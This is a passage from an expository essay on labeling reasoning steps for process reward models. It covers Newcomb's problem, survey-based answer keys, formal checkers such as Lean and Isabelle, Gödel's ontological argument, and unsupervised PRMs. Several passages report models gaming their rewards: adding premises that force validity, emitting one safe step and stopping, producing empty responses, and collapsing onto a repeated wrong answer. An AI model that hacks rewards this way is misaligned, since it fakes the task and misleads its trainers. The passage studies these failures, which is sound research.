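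The most convenient conclusion to store is the author's own, since every essay comes with one. A step's label then reflects whether the step helps the completer guess that conclusion. Every essay would count as having reached the correct answer, and a well-argued essay would differ from a badly argued one only in how predictable it was. Candor would lower the score, because when a two-boxer makes the true and important concession that people who take both boxes almost always leave with $1,000, some of the rollouts will turn toward one-boxing. The same sentence about the filled boxes would also get one label in an essay for two-boxing and a different one in an essay that quotes and accepts it but argues for one-boxing.

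A developer might prefer the majority view of experts, which doesn't change from essay to essay. The obvious source is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which had about 100 questions and was completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 English-publishing philosophers contacted. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if determinism is true. Most compatibilists also think people can deserve blame even if determinism is true, so this key would mark the conclusion of the free-will argument as false. The argument's steps would then score well only when they led the completer away from that conclusion. This would count against the final inference as well as the disputed principle about blame, although many compatibilists accept the inference and reject the principle.

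Newcomb's problem had no majority answer to store. Among respondents who knew the problem well enough to answer, 39.0% favored taking both boxes, 31.2% favored taking one, and 30.2% gave some other answer. (A few respondents endorsed more than one option.) Which of the two choices is more popular also depends on who answers. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* lists 17 groups of respondents in which one-boxing was at least as common as two-boxing. Among those who favored virtue ethics, for example, one-boxing led by 112 to 100. Gardner's correspondents favored one-boxing by more than two to one.

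The survey results on aesthetic value show how much such a key can depend on who is polled and when. Between 2009 and 2020, the leading answer at a comparable set of philosophy departments changed from "objective" to "subjective". In the wider 2020 sample, "objective" led by 43.5% to 40.6%. A developer would have to choose between the two 2020 results, and that choice would decide the labels on every argument about the subject.

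If most philosophers who have thought carefully about a question agree, an outsider has some reason to believe them. The survey's organizers did not offer their results as a guide to the truth, though, because they thought it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. Even if the majority were reliable about conclusions, that would not establish which steps are correct, and the labels are for steps. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, argue that the causal dominance principle, the crucial premise of the standard argument for two-boxing, is false, and they defend two-boxing with a different argument. If they are right on both counts, "take both" is the correct key, and a rollout that gets there by the standard argument counts as a success despite its false premise. The face-mask solution had the same defect, even though its answer was known for certain.

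The third candidate, self-consistency, requires the fewest resources. It samples several answers from a model and treats the most common one as correct. If the program takes the majority from the same eight rollouts that it is scoring, the key in the Newcomb example is "take both", the answer five of them reached. With two possible answers, the majority answer always has at least half of the rollouts, so no step can have a soft estimate below 0.5 and every step passes the hard test. The label then measures how much the rollouts agree. Training with this agreement as the reward tends to collapse, since a model can score well by repeating one answer.

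The program could instead get the majority by asking the model the whole question from scratch. A label would then mean that the step leaves the model's usual opinion unchanged. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test in which seven models current in early 2026, from seven developers, all recommended taking one box. A key from these models would give the step about the filled boxes 0.375, while a key from the plurality of philosophers would give it 0.625. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the post suggests they may have picked up the view from people who write about decision theory online, or from raters who found it thoughtful, though it allows that one-boxing may be right.

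The tester then asked what would happen if the prize in Box 2 were $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth about $991 on average and taking both is worth about $1,010. Grok did nearly the same calculation and still chose one box. The size of the prize doesn't affect whether the choice can change the contents. But if DeepSeek supplied the key, changing the prize would change the key, and therefore the label on that step, even if the eight rollouts were the same.

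Further training can also change an answer key made from a model's answers. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that reinforcement learning moved Kimi K2.6 toward causal decision theory. The same argument could get different labels depending on whether the key came from the model before or after such training.

### Rewarding steps that make a reference text more likely

All of these keys reduce a position to a short conclusion. Another method compares the reasoning with a longer reference text, which can in principle reward a good step in an argument that ends badly. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a reward for questions whose answers vary too much in wording for a program to match exactly. The model receives a question and its true answer, then writes several chains of reasoning from one to the other. The chain that makes the true answer most probable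 becomes the reference.

The program then divides a new attempt into equal pieces and scores each piece except the last as follows:

r(step i) = max over t of [ log P(s_t | question, steps 1 to i) − log P(s_t | question, steps hidden) ]

Here s_t is the part of the reference from position t onward, and the probabilities come from the model being trained. If the rest of the reference has a log-probability of −40 with the steps hidden and −31 with them visible, the gain is 9. The program computes the gain for every starting point t and keeps the largest. The comparison hides all the reasoning so far, so a poor step can get credit for good steps before it. The last piece gets a score for how probable it makes the true answer.

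In an example from the paper, two attempts both reach a wrong answer. A step that analyzes the wrong dates gets a step reward of 0.12, while a step in the other attempt that identifies the right entities gets 0.87. With this reward, a small model answered 70.7% of questions correctly on a reading-comprehension test, compared with 68.4% without it. On medical questions, it answered 24.3% correctly, compared with 22.9% for the next-best method.

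This method depends a good deal on the true answer. Zhong and colleagues chose tasks with open-ended wording but objectively correct outcomes, and they used the true answer both to write the candidate references and to choose among them. When they picked a reference at random instead, accuracy on the reading test fell to 66.2%, lower than with no step reward.

For Newcomb's problem, a developer would have to supply the reference, perhaps a published defense of two-boxing. The reward would then measure how much a step helps the model predict that essay. This would catch some faults, since a sentence as confused as "2 days in a day" would seldom make a careful essay more probable. But the reward would also favor steps that share the essay's subject and vocabulary, whichever side they support. One-boxers often set out the case for two-boxing before they attack it, as *Two-boxing is irrational*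 does, so the step about the filled boxes could make their essays more probable too. If the reference contained a mistake, a step leading up to the mistake would receive a higher reward than a step that exposed it.

Using several references from different camps would reduce the bias toward any one conclusion. But the label would then measure how closely a step resembles the existing literature, and new objections would get some of the lowest scores. Some of those objections would be bad, but much of the progress in philosophy comes from the good ones.

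### Smaller questions that do have answers

The best defense of rollouts is that philosophical disputes contain many smaller questions that people have settled. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one that has no accessible ground truth and no accepted method for resolving it, but on which argument can still make progress. It points out that many subjects mix such questions with ordinary ones. For example, what properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question, while whether a given set of those properties is inconsistent is a mathematical one.

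Decision theory has the same mixture, and Redwood Research's DTBench test separates the two. It has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, reports accuracy only on the 407 questions with correct answers. The distinction held up in practice in *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, where a model that usually recommended one box correctly answered that a follower of causal decision theory would take both.

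The rollout procedure works for a question like that one because, as in mathematics, there is a real answer key. The definition of causal decision theory makes "take both" the correct answer. Most continuations of the step about the filled boxes should reach it. A step that misapplies the theory, such as "Causal decision theory tells you to treat your choice as evidence about Box 2", should lead many continuations to the wrong answer.

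However, a short list of possible answers makes the labels noisier. Random guessing scores 40% on the 407 questions. If a false step leaves the completer guessing at that rate, there is a 98.3% chance (1 − 0.6⁸) that at least one of eight rollouts will be correct and the hard estimate will pass the step. By contrast, a completer will almost never guess that a chessboard has 12,988,816 domino coverings. The soft estimate is more reliable if the developer compares it with 0.4 instead of 0.

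The completer can also be too good at recovering from a false step. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of these questions right. A completer that strong would often notice a false step and correct it, as the better Qwen model did in the tests by Ding and colleagues, so a developer would need a weaker completer or harder questions. She would also need many more questions, since there are only 407 and the *Math-Shepherd* training set has 440,000 examples. Experts wrote the 407 by hand, and a second expert checked each one.

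Counterexamples are harder to settle than implications. Nozick considered the one-boxers' rule that one should use dominance only when the choice leaves the probabilities of the relevant facts unchanged, and expected utility otherwise. He tested it on a man who may have inherited a gene that causes both a fatal disease and a scholarly temperament. The man would rather be an academic than play baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Under the rule, he should play baseball, even though his career can't alter his genes. Nozick thought this reasoning "perfectly wild" and rejected the rule.

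The question "What does the rule recommend here?" has an answer once the case specifies the probabilities. Specifying them takes some care, because the man's preference for academic life may already be evidence of the gene, in which case choosing baseball would bring him little or no further good news. If the case is carefully specified, rollouts could label the steps that lead to the baseball verdict, but not the next step, "so the rule is wrong about Newcomb's problem". Nozick warned that whatever makes one case clear and a similar one hard may also affect which decision is right.

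Even the standard counterexample to the view that knowledge is justified true belief has not persuaded everyone. Someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time forms a true belief with good reason, but most philosophers would say that he doesn't know the time. In the 2020 survey, 23.6% of respondents still accepted or leaned toward the justified true belief view. A developer who stored "the counterexample works" as the correct answer would have much more expert support than for either answer to Newcomb's problem, but the answer key would still rest on agreement.

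Labels from a settled question also can't simply carry over to the open one. "Choose the act that causes the best outcome" is a correct step in an answer to "What does causal decision theory recommend?" because it states the theory, but it is the disputed premise in an answer to "How many boxes should I take?" In the free-will argument, rollouts could help label the claim that no one is to blame if blame requires the ability to do otherwise and determinism rules that ability out. They would not label the principle that blame requires that ability. Rollouts there could mostly label whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, and a program that checks validity can test that directly, without a completer.

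## What a formal checker can and cannot label in a philosophical argument

A formal checker, such as a logic solver or a proof assistant, tests whether one statement follows from others. It needs no answer key or completer, and its result doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the conclusion. It provides ground truth about whether a step follows, in philosophy as well as in mathematics. But it works only on statements in a formal language, so somebody has to translate the argument first.

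### From a sentence to a label

To label a step, a person or a language model writes the step as a formula φ and the earlier lines it relies on as a set of formulas Γ. The checker then looks for a proof of φ from Γ, or for a counterexample, meaning a situation in which every formula in Γ is true and φ is false. The step gets a 1 if the checker finds a proof, a 0 if it finds a counterexample, and no label if it finds neither in the time allowed.

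In the rectangle problem, step 3 goes from 6w = 36 to w = 8. A solver looks for a number other than 8 that satisfies 6w = 36, finds 6, and labels the step 0. Step 4 multiplies a width of 8 by a length of 16 to get 128, which follows from the earlier lines, so the solver labels it 1. Rollouts gave step 4 a 0 because no completion recovered from the wrong width. A checker can assess an inference even when the lines before it are false, which is useful in philosophy, where a labeler has to assess steps that rest on disputed premises.

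A solver searches for a proof on its own. With a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, a person or a model usually supplies the proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it. *AIProver* (2026), which translates mathematical research into Lean, divides the work between Lean and a judge. Lean certifies that the formal text is well formed and that the proof has no gaps, while the judge decides whether the formal proof follows the strategy of the written one without new assumptions. Some PRMs also combine a checker with a judge. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), a program discards steps with invalid mathematics and a neural model scores the rest.

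### Checking steps against written rules

Some fields have written rules for the reasoning itself. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained a model to assess the risk of bias in clinical trials, which reviewers do by answering a fixed series of questions. To assess how a trial assigned its patients, they ask whether the paper reports a method, whether the method was random, whether anyone could have predicted the sequence, and whether the groups were unbalanced from the start. A decision tree turns the answers into a rating, such as high risk for a non-random method or moderate risk for an unreported one.

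The researchers call their method a Verifiable Process Reward Model. A program compares each step with a reference and computes the reward

r_t = w₁ × (score for asking the right question) + w₂ × (score for giving the right answer)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed in advance. It adds up these rewards and includes another for the final rating. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave the correct rating in 87.9% of 1,846 test cases, compared with 81.5% for the same model rewarded only for the final rating. Two versions that got their step rewards from neural models did worse than either, at 78.2% and 76.8%. The model's rating also agreed with the one implied by its own steps in 89.5% of cases.

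However, the rules only determine how to combine the answers. They can't establish whether the sequence in a particular trial was predictable. The reference answers to such questions came from another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, which received the paper and the correct rating and wrote steps to justify that rating. Two master's students checked 20 of these examples and found 96.7% of the labels correct. The program's comparison is exact, but it compares each step with a model's judgment. The method also depended on the reward for the final rating. Without that reward, accuracy fell to 40.2%.

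Philosophy has no correct ratings and no agreed series of questions. The main rules a program could apply to most philosophical arguments are the rules of logic.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers agree with David Hume that premises that only describe what is the case can't establish what anyone ought to do. The dataset by Cooper and colleagues includes an argument offered as a counterexample. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

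Let M stand for "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" and B(p) for "Aunt Dahlia believes that p". The argument becomes:

1. B(M)
2. For every p, B(p) → p
3. Therefore, M

The proof puts M in place of p in the second premise, which gives B(M) → M, and combines this with the first premise. In Lean, it takes one line:

`example (B : Prop → Prop) (M : Prop) (h1 : B M) (h2 : ∀ p, B p → p) : M := h2 M h1`

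Lean accepts the proof, so the inference gets a 1. That label is correct, and both sides of the dispute would agree with it.

They dispute whether the second premise is purely descriptive. The argument presents it as a claim about the truth of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. According to one critique in the dataset, the premise has to imply that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do, which is a moral claim. The formal proof helps locate the problem because it uses only one part of the second premise, B(M) → M, which has an "ought" on the right-hand side. But the formalization doesn't represent the claim that the premise is descriptive, so Lean never tests that claim and would give the same label if M meant "It will rain tomorrow".

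A developer might add a rule that a premise is descriptive if it doesn't contain the word "ought". This rule would flag the first premise, which mentions an "ought" only as something Aunt Dahlia believes, and pass the second. The experts who rated the critiques judged the first premise descriptive and the second not. A better rule would need a definition of "descriptive", and the dispute is largely over that definition.

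Someone other than the checker must therefore judge whether the formulas mean the same as the sentences they translate, whether the premises are true, and whether a formal concept captures the ordinary one.

### Whether the translation is faithful

In this formalization, if Aunt Dahlia believes one truth, she believes them all, including every undiscovered law of physics. This is because Lean's standard axioms treat two propositions as identical if each implies the other, and any two true propositions do. The argument's conclusion doesn't depend on this. But if we added a premise that there is some truth she doesn't believe, the formal premises would contradict each other, and Lean could then prove anything from them.

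In the free-will argument, the label can depend on the translation. If the translator adds the missing principle about blame and uses one predicate for "could have done otherwise" throughout, the solver labels the inference 1. If she uses a separate predicate for each sense of "could", one in the principle and the other in the claim about determinism, the solver finds a counterexample and labels the inference 0. In the counterexample, determinism is true and someone is to blame because she would have acted differently had she tried. Both labels are correct for their formulas, so someone has to decide which formulas represent the essay.

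Mathematics provides the clearest measurements of how often translations go wrong. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations from an agent based on GPT-5.2, but only 57.7% of the agent's translations both passed Lean and satisfied two model judges that the meaning was the same. Human reviewers examined the 67 statements that Lean accepted and the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were mistranslations, which is 27% of all the agent's translations that Lean accepted.

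One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions but doesn't contain the identity. The agent had turned a true claim into a false one that Lean still accepted as well formed.

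Across the different versions of the agent, feedback from Lean raised the share of statements that Lean accepted by 49.3 percentage points, but translations that failed the test of meaning made up 22.1 of those points. A model trained with a checker's verdict as the reward could likewise learn to produce statements that the checker accepts but that don't preserve the meaning.

Newer models do much better. With one attempt per statement and no tools, Lean accepted 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's. A model judge rejected 54 of these translations, but two other models reviewed the rejections more closely and attributed only 4 to translation errors. One of these reviewers was Opus 5.5 itself, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, so the total error rate is unknown. Still, serious mistranslation of textbook mathematics is probably becoming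 uncommon.

Philosophical prose is harder to translate because it often has no single clear meaning. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) partly address this by linking each phrase of the informal statement to its formal counterpart and labeling each link under an explicitly stated interpretation. A labeler of the free-will argument could treat the word "could" the same way, which would at least record the chosen meaning.

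### Making an argument valid by adding a premise

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses arguments closer to philosophy, from sources such as debating handbooks and newspaper columns. A model rewrites each argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, then translates the list into first-order logic. A solver checks whether the argument is valid. The model then translates the formulas back into English, and a model judge compares the result with the original. If either check fails, the model tries again.

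A system can score perfectly on validity but poorly on faithfulness. An earlier system with a similar design produced valid reconstructions every time, but when a judge compared them with the new system's for faithfulness, the earlier system won only 21.4% of the comparisons, excluding ties. GPT-5.2 without a solver produced valid reconstructions only 80.8% of the time but won 48.8% of its comparisons. These win rates rank the systems but don't measure how many reconstructions distort the original.

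The difficulty seems to arise before the translation into logic. Human checkers found that the model translated finished premises into formulas with 99.0% accuracy. Identifying the premises is harder, because the original texts left about 41% of those in the final dataset unstated.

Many of these arguments were never meant to be deductively valid. Following a practice from informal logic, Ryu and colleagues make them valid by adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." Suppose someone argues that a suspect's fingerprints are on the gun, so she fired it. Adding the premise "If her fingerprints are on the gun, she fired it" makes the argument valid. This can help readers see the assumption and question it. But the same method makes any argument valid, however bad, so the checker's label doesn't indicate the quality of the reasoning unless someone also judges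 the added premise.

A model could easily learn to make an argument valid by adding a premise that links the other premises to the conclusion. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) describes a project that rewards models for well-formed formulas, valid inferences and the absence of irrelevant premises, and warns that such rewards raise the risk of reward hacking. One of its sample solutions argues that campaign groups called Super PACs show the growing power of moneyed interests. The formal version is valid because of an added premise that if such groups are reshaping elections and empowering their donors, then the power of moneyed interests is growing. The test for irrelevant premises can't catch this, since the proof needs the added premise.

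Checkers also accept whatever a translator enters as an axiom. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to formalize everyday inferences in Isabelle and write as axioms the explanations that connect premise and conclusion. Isabelle doesn't require a proof of an axiom, so a false explanation would support the conclusion just as well as a true one.

### Gödel's ontological argument

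Computer studies of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God show how much checkers can contribute when experts do the translation. Gödel starts from the idea of a "positive" property and calls a being Godlike if it has every positive property. The logician Dana Scott's version has five axioms:

1. Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily entails is also positive.
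3. Being Godlike is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The conclusion of Gödel's ontological argument is that a Godlike being necessarily exists. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo checked the argument by computer in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013) and found that, in Dana Scott's version, the axioms are consistent and the conclusion follows from them.

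Gödel's own version turned out to be inconsistent. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reproduces his manuscript with the responsible axioms highlighted. Gödel defined a thing's essence as a property that necessarily entails all its properties, but he didn't require the thing to have that essence. A property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself, entails every property, so it counts as an essence of everything. In Gödel's sense, a thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences must belong to something. Since nothing can be different from itself, nothing can exist necessarily. But the axioms make necessary existence a positive property and imply that every positive property could belong to something, so they contradict this result. Scott's definition avoids the contradiction by requiring a thing to have its essence.

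Scott's version implies φ → □φ for any statement φ, where □ means "necessarily", so whatever is true could not have been otherwise. Many philosophers find this consequence, called "modal collapse", unacceptable. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed it out, and researchers later used computers to confirm it. They also confirmed that variants by Anderson and Fitting avoid it.

A recent dispute about the collapse shows the limits of formal checking. Odifreddi and Gomes argued that the collapse occurs in any argument where the positive properties form an ultrafilter (roughly, a maximal consistent collection) generated by God. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, refutes this with a model that has two possible worlds and one individual. The positive properties in each world are exactly the ones the individual has there, so the individual is Godlike in both. A statement that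 is true only in the second world is not necessarily true there, so there is no collapse. Isabelle checked every claim about this model, and Anthropic's Claude helped with the formalization.

Benzmüller also proved that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each world, modal collapse is equivalent to axiom 4. The proof uses properties such as "being such that q", which everything has if q is true and nothing has if q is false. This property is positive in exactly the worlds where q is true. If positive properties must remain positive in every possible world, then so must q remain true.

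These results leave all three kinds of judgment open. If Odifreddi and Gomes meant a single ultrafilter that is the same in every world, their claim is correct for Gödel's positive properties. Benzmüller acknowledges this and describes the remaining disagreement as a question of whether axiom 4 belongs to the ultrafilter structure, "not a theorem". He also leaves open whether anyone can justify the possibility of a Godlike being without assuming that one exists. When Anselm, who devised the first ontological argument, described a being than which nothing greater can be conceived, he may not have meant one that has every "positive" property. Cooper and colleagues include this kind of question, whether a formalization faithfully represents an intuitive concept, among those that have no accessible ground truth.

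The same work shows why a step should not be labeled 0 just because a prover fails to derive it. When Gödel's axiom about combining positive properties covered only two at a time, automated provers failed to derive that a Godlike being is possible. A program that searches for finite counterexamples could not settle the question either, because the only counterexamples are infinite. Benzmüller had to construct one explicitly to show that the claim does not follow.

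### An impossibility theorem in population ethics

A checker can do even more with impossibility theorems, which claim only that certain principles cannot all be true. A simple one, based on an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer, compares three populations. The numbers represent how well each person's life goes, and a life above zero is worth living.

| Population | Members | Total welfare |
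|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same million at 101, and 999 million more at 1 | 1,100 million |
| Z | The same billion people as A+, all at 2 | 2,000 million |

Suppose everyone in population A becomes better off and new people with lives worth living join them, forming population A+. According to one principle, A+ is better than A. According to another, if two populations contain the same people, the one with higher total and average welfare and more equality is better, so population Z is better than A+. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion because it implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

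A solver can check the arithmetic, both applications of the principles, and the final inference. It can then confirm that transitivity, the two principles, and the denial that Z is better than A can't all be true, but it can't identify which of them is false. Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, while other philosophers reject transitivity or one of the principles. They may also question whether a single number can represent how well a life goes.

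Even so, the result shows that a labeler who marks all four claims as correct has made a mistake, and a program can detect the mistake without knowing which label is wrong. Checkers can therefore help audit labels from people and models, including labels for premises that a checker can't assess directly.

### Which steps a checker can label

Checkers can also help interpret an argument by working out what follows from each reading. In their discussion of Gödel, Odifreddi and Gomes use the premise that two properties with the same extension are either both positive or both not. "The same extension" could mean that the properties belong to the same individuals in the actual world, as when the tallest person in a room is also the oldest, or that they do so in every possible world. Benzmüller found that the premise follows from Gödel's axioms only on the second reading, and that Odifreddi and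 Gomes's proof needs only that reading.

A definition may be the most disputed step in a philosophical argument. A program can test whether the definition is well formed and whether it leads to a contradiction, as Gödel's definition of an essence did. But *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for translating advanced mathematics, points out that earlier measures of faithfulness did not cover definitions.

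| Type of step | Example | Can a checker label it? | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | From B(M) and B(M) → M, infer M | Yes, if it finds a proof or a counterexample | Whether the formulas match the text |
| Definition | An essence entails all of a thing's properties | Partly: whether it is well formed and consistent with the axioms | Whether it captures the intended concept |
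| Premise | All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true | Usually not: it can test for conflict with other premises and whether the proof needs it | Whether it is true |
| Appeal to intuition | The driver whose brakes failed is not to blame | No: it can only test whether a stated principle conflicts with it | Whether the intuition is reliable |
| Interpretation | "Could" means "would have, had she tried" | No: it can only work out what follows from each reading | Which reading fits the argument |

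## Labeling steps by a model's own judgment, with no answers at all

A model can be used to judge whether a premise is true or an intuition is reliable, neither of which a checker can establish. In mathematics, such judgments can be very useful even without an answer key to compare them with. Two recent methods trained PRMs on models' judgments alone, without the correct final answers that FreePRM and similar methods still used. In several tests, these PRMs matched or beat PRMs trained with human labels or correct answers, which is the strongest evidence that step labels don't need ground truth.

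### Reading labels from a model's probabilities

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes one of these methods, uPRM. Researchers at EPFL in Switzerland took the solutions in PRM800K without their human labels and used a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to locate the first error in each. They relied on the model's probabilities rather than a written verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so a program can put "+" (correct) or "−" (incorrect) after each step and look up that mark's probability.

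To test whether step j is the first error, the program puts a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j. The score for that position is:

S(j) = log p⁺(1) + … + log p⁺(j − 1) + log p⁻(j)

Here p⁺(t) and p⁻(t) are the model's probabilities for a plus and a minus after step t, rescaled to add up to 1. To test whether the solution is free of errors, the program puts a plus after every step.

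In the rectangle problem, step 3 wrongly gives the width as 8. Suppose the model's probability for a plus is 0.95 after step 1, 0.90 after step 2, 0.40 after step 3 and 0.70 after step 4.

| Hypothesis | Marks | Product of the probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 is the first error | − | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Step 2 is the first error | + − | 0.095 | −2.35 |
| Step 3 is the first error | + + − | 0.513 | −0.67 |
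| Step 4 is the first error | + + + − | 0.103 | −2.28 |
| No error | + + + + | 0.239 | −1.43 |

Step 3 correctly gets the highest score. Up to this point, the method is an ordinary model judge with an unusual way of reporting its verdict. uPRM adds joint scoring. The program joins about 13 marked solutions into one long text, so the probability of a mark on a later solution depends on the marks on all the earlier ones. Because language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, accurate marks on the first twelve solutions make an accurate mark on the thirteenth more probable, and the whole set scores well.

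Marks can also form a pattern that has nothing to do with what the steps contain. If every solution has a minus after its first step, the model will predict another minus there, whatever the step says. The same happens if every solution has only pluses. The researchers found that both patterns got misleadingly high scores, so they added a penalty that applies only when solutions with either pattern make up more than 75% of the batch, with longer solutions counting slightly more.

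This correction removes the two false optima that the researchers had noticed, which anyone familiar with mathematics would see are implausible as labels. A false optimum in philosophy might be harder to recognize. Labels that marked the dominance principle as the error in every argument for two-boxing would be consistent, and many one-boxers would think them correct, but labels that approved the principle everywhere would be equally consistent. Joint scoring would favor whichever pattern was more probable under the model. The penalty would not apply to labels that fault the principle, since few arguments open with it.

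To turn the scores into a PRM, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to the same Qwen model. They trained it with reinforcement learning to propose error positions with high joint scores, and added a bonus for spreading its predictions over several positions. When the bonus was too small, the PRM was assigning labels with near certainty within 400 updates and reached the highest joint scores of all, which the researchers took as a warning sign of overfitting. They set the bonus using the training curves and no labels. Once trained, uPRM scores each solution separately.

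### What uPRM achieved

On ProcessBench, the researchers compared uPRM with the model it came from, using the same probabilities but scoring one solution at a time. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) instead tested that model by prompting it to act as a critic.

| F1 score | Grade-school problems | MATH competition problems | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, scoring solutions separately | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
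| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Base model, prompted as a critic | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |

Joint scoring clearly helped, especially on the hardest problems. But the base model did better as a critic on all four sets, probably because a critic can work through the mathematics in writing before judging the solution. The training seems to have recovered much of the model's existing judgment without improving on it. On Omni-MATH, uPRM found the first error in 34% of flawed solutions and approved 48% of correct ones.

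The researchers also trained a version of uPRM on the human labels from PRM800K. When each PRM picked the best of eight solutions, uPRM's choices were correct 60.1% of the time and the human-label version's 60.0%. The test barely distinguishes one PRM from another, so the similar scores are weak evidence that uPRM's training works as well as human labels. All ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including the one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* rollout labels, which is poor at finding errors. Perfect choices would have scored 69.1%.

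The results from reinforcement learning are more impressive. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks after training on uPRM's scores, compared with 43.2% after training on correct final answers. For a 7-billion-parameter version, the averages were 54.3% and 52.6%. Training the larger model on the twin's scores broke down within 50 updates, when the model began to produce empty or nearly empty responses, which received a reward of about 0.65 from the twin.

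uPRM was harder to exploit but not immune. After about 100 updates on its scores, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model learned to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it set out the two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, solved neither, and received a reward of 0.99. The reward was roughly the lowest score of any step, so a response with a single safe step had nothing to bring it down.

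In mathematics, such a response is obviously unfinished. An essay on free will that distinguished two senses of "could" and then stopped would earn the same kind of reward, but it would look much more respectable because many philosophy papers do little more than draw distinctions.

### Sixteen verdicts on every step

Rahman and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of California, Los Angeles, had one model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then judged each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer. Each time, it gave written reasons and marked each step correct or incorrect. The majority verdict became the step's label, so if 11 of the 16 passes marked step 3 of the rectangle solution as incorrect, the step was labeled incorrect.

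The program then randomly picked one assessment, out of the 16, that agreed with the majority on every step. The selected assessments became the training data for a 14-billion-parameter PRM. One version of the PRM gave only its verdicts, and another wrote its reasons first.

| How the judge produced the labels | ProcessBench F1, verdicts only | ProcessBench F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One assessment | 63.9 | 59.8 |
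| One assessment, which the judge then criticized and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Assessment with the correct answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Majority vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on each step gave better labels than showing the judge the correct answer. Voting led by only 1.1 points in the first column, but it also led in the second, and the verdicts-only PRM was ahead on all four parts of ProcessBench. Seeing the answer still helped when the judge made a single assessment, raising the score by 2.5 points. The comparison doesn't include a judge that both saw the answer and voted 16 times.

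The researchers then used the PRM that writes its reasons to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the same model trained on correct answers and 34.5% before either kind of training. Rewards assigned by coin flip produced no improvement, so the gain didn't come from the training procedure alone. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, the lead over the model trained on correct answers was only one problem each year.

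The reward in this experiment was the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict, provided the response had the right format. The step judgments affected the reward only because the PRM wrote them before its verdict. Using the step judgments to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce raised the score from 41.1% to 44.0% on a different three-benchmark average. This version left out any step whose label disagreed with the verdict on the whole solution, such as a correct step in a failed attempt.

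### How models exploited the rewards

Rahman and colleagues also used self-consistency as the reward, without a PRM, by favoring the most common of 16 answers. At first, accuracy kept pace with that of training on correct answers. It collapsed after 150 updates because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Other researchers have seen the same rise and fall. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. All of them made the model worse when training ran long enough on a large set of problems, though small sets were safer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) explains the collapse with a proof that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not it is correct. *Checking the Checkers*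 (2026) describes one run in which the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates while the reward kept rising.

Training a separate PRM on the votes avoided this collapse, but Rahman and colleagues report three ways the model then learned to exploit the PRM.

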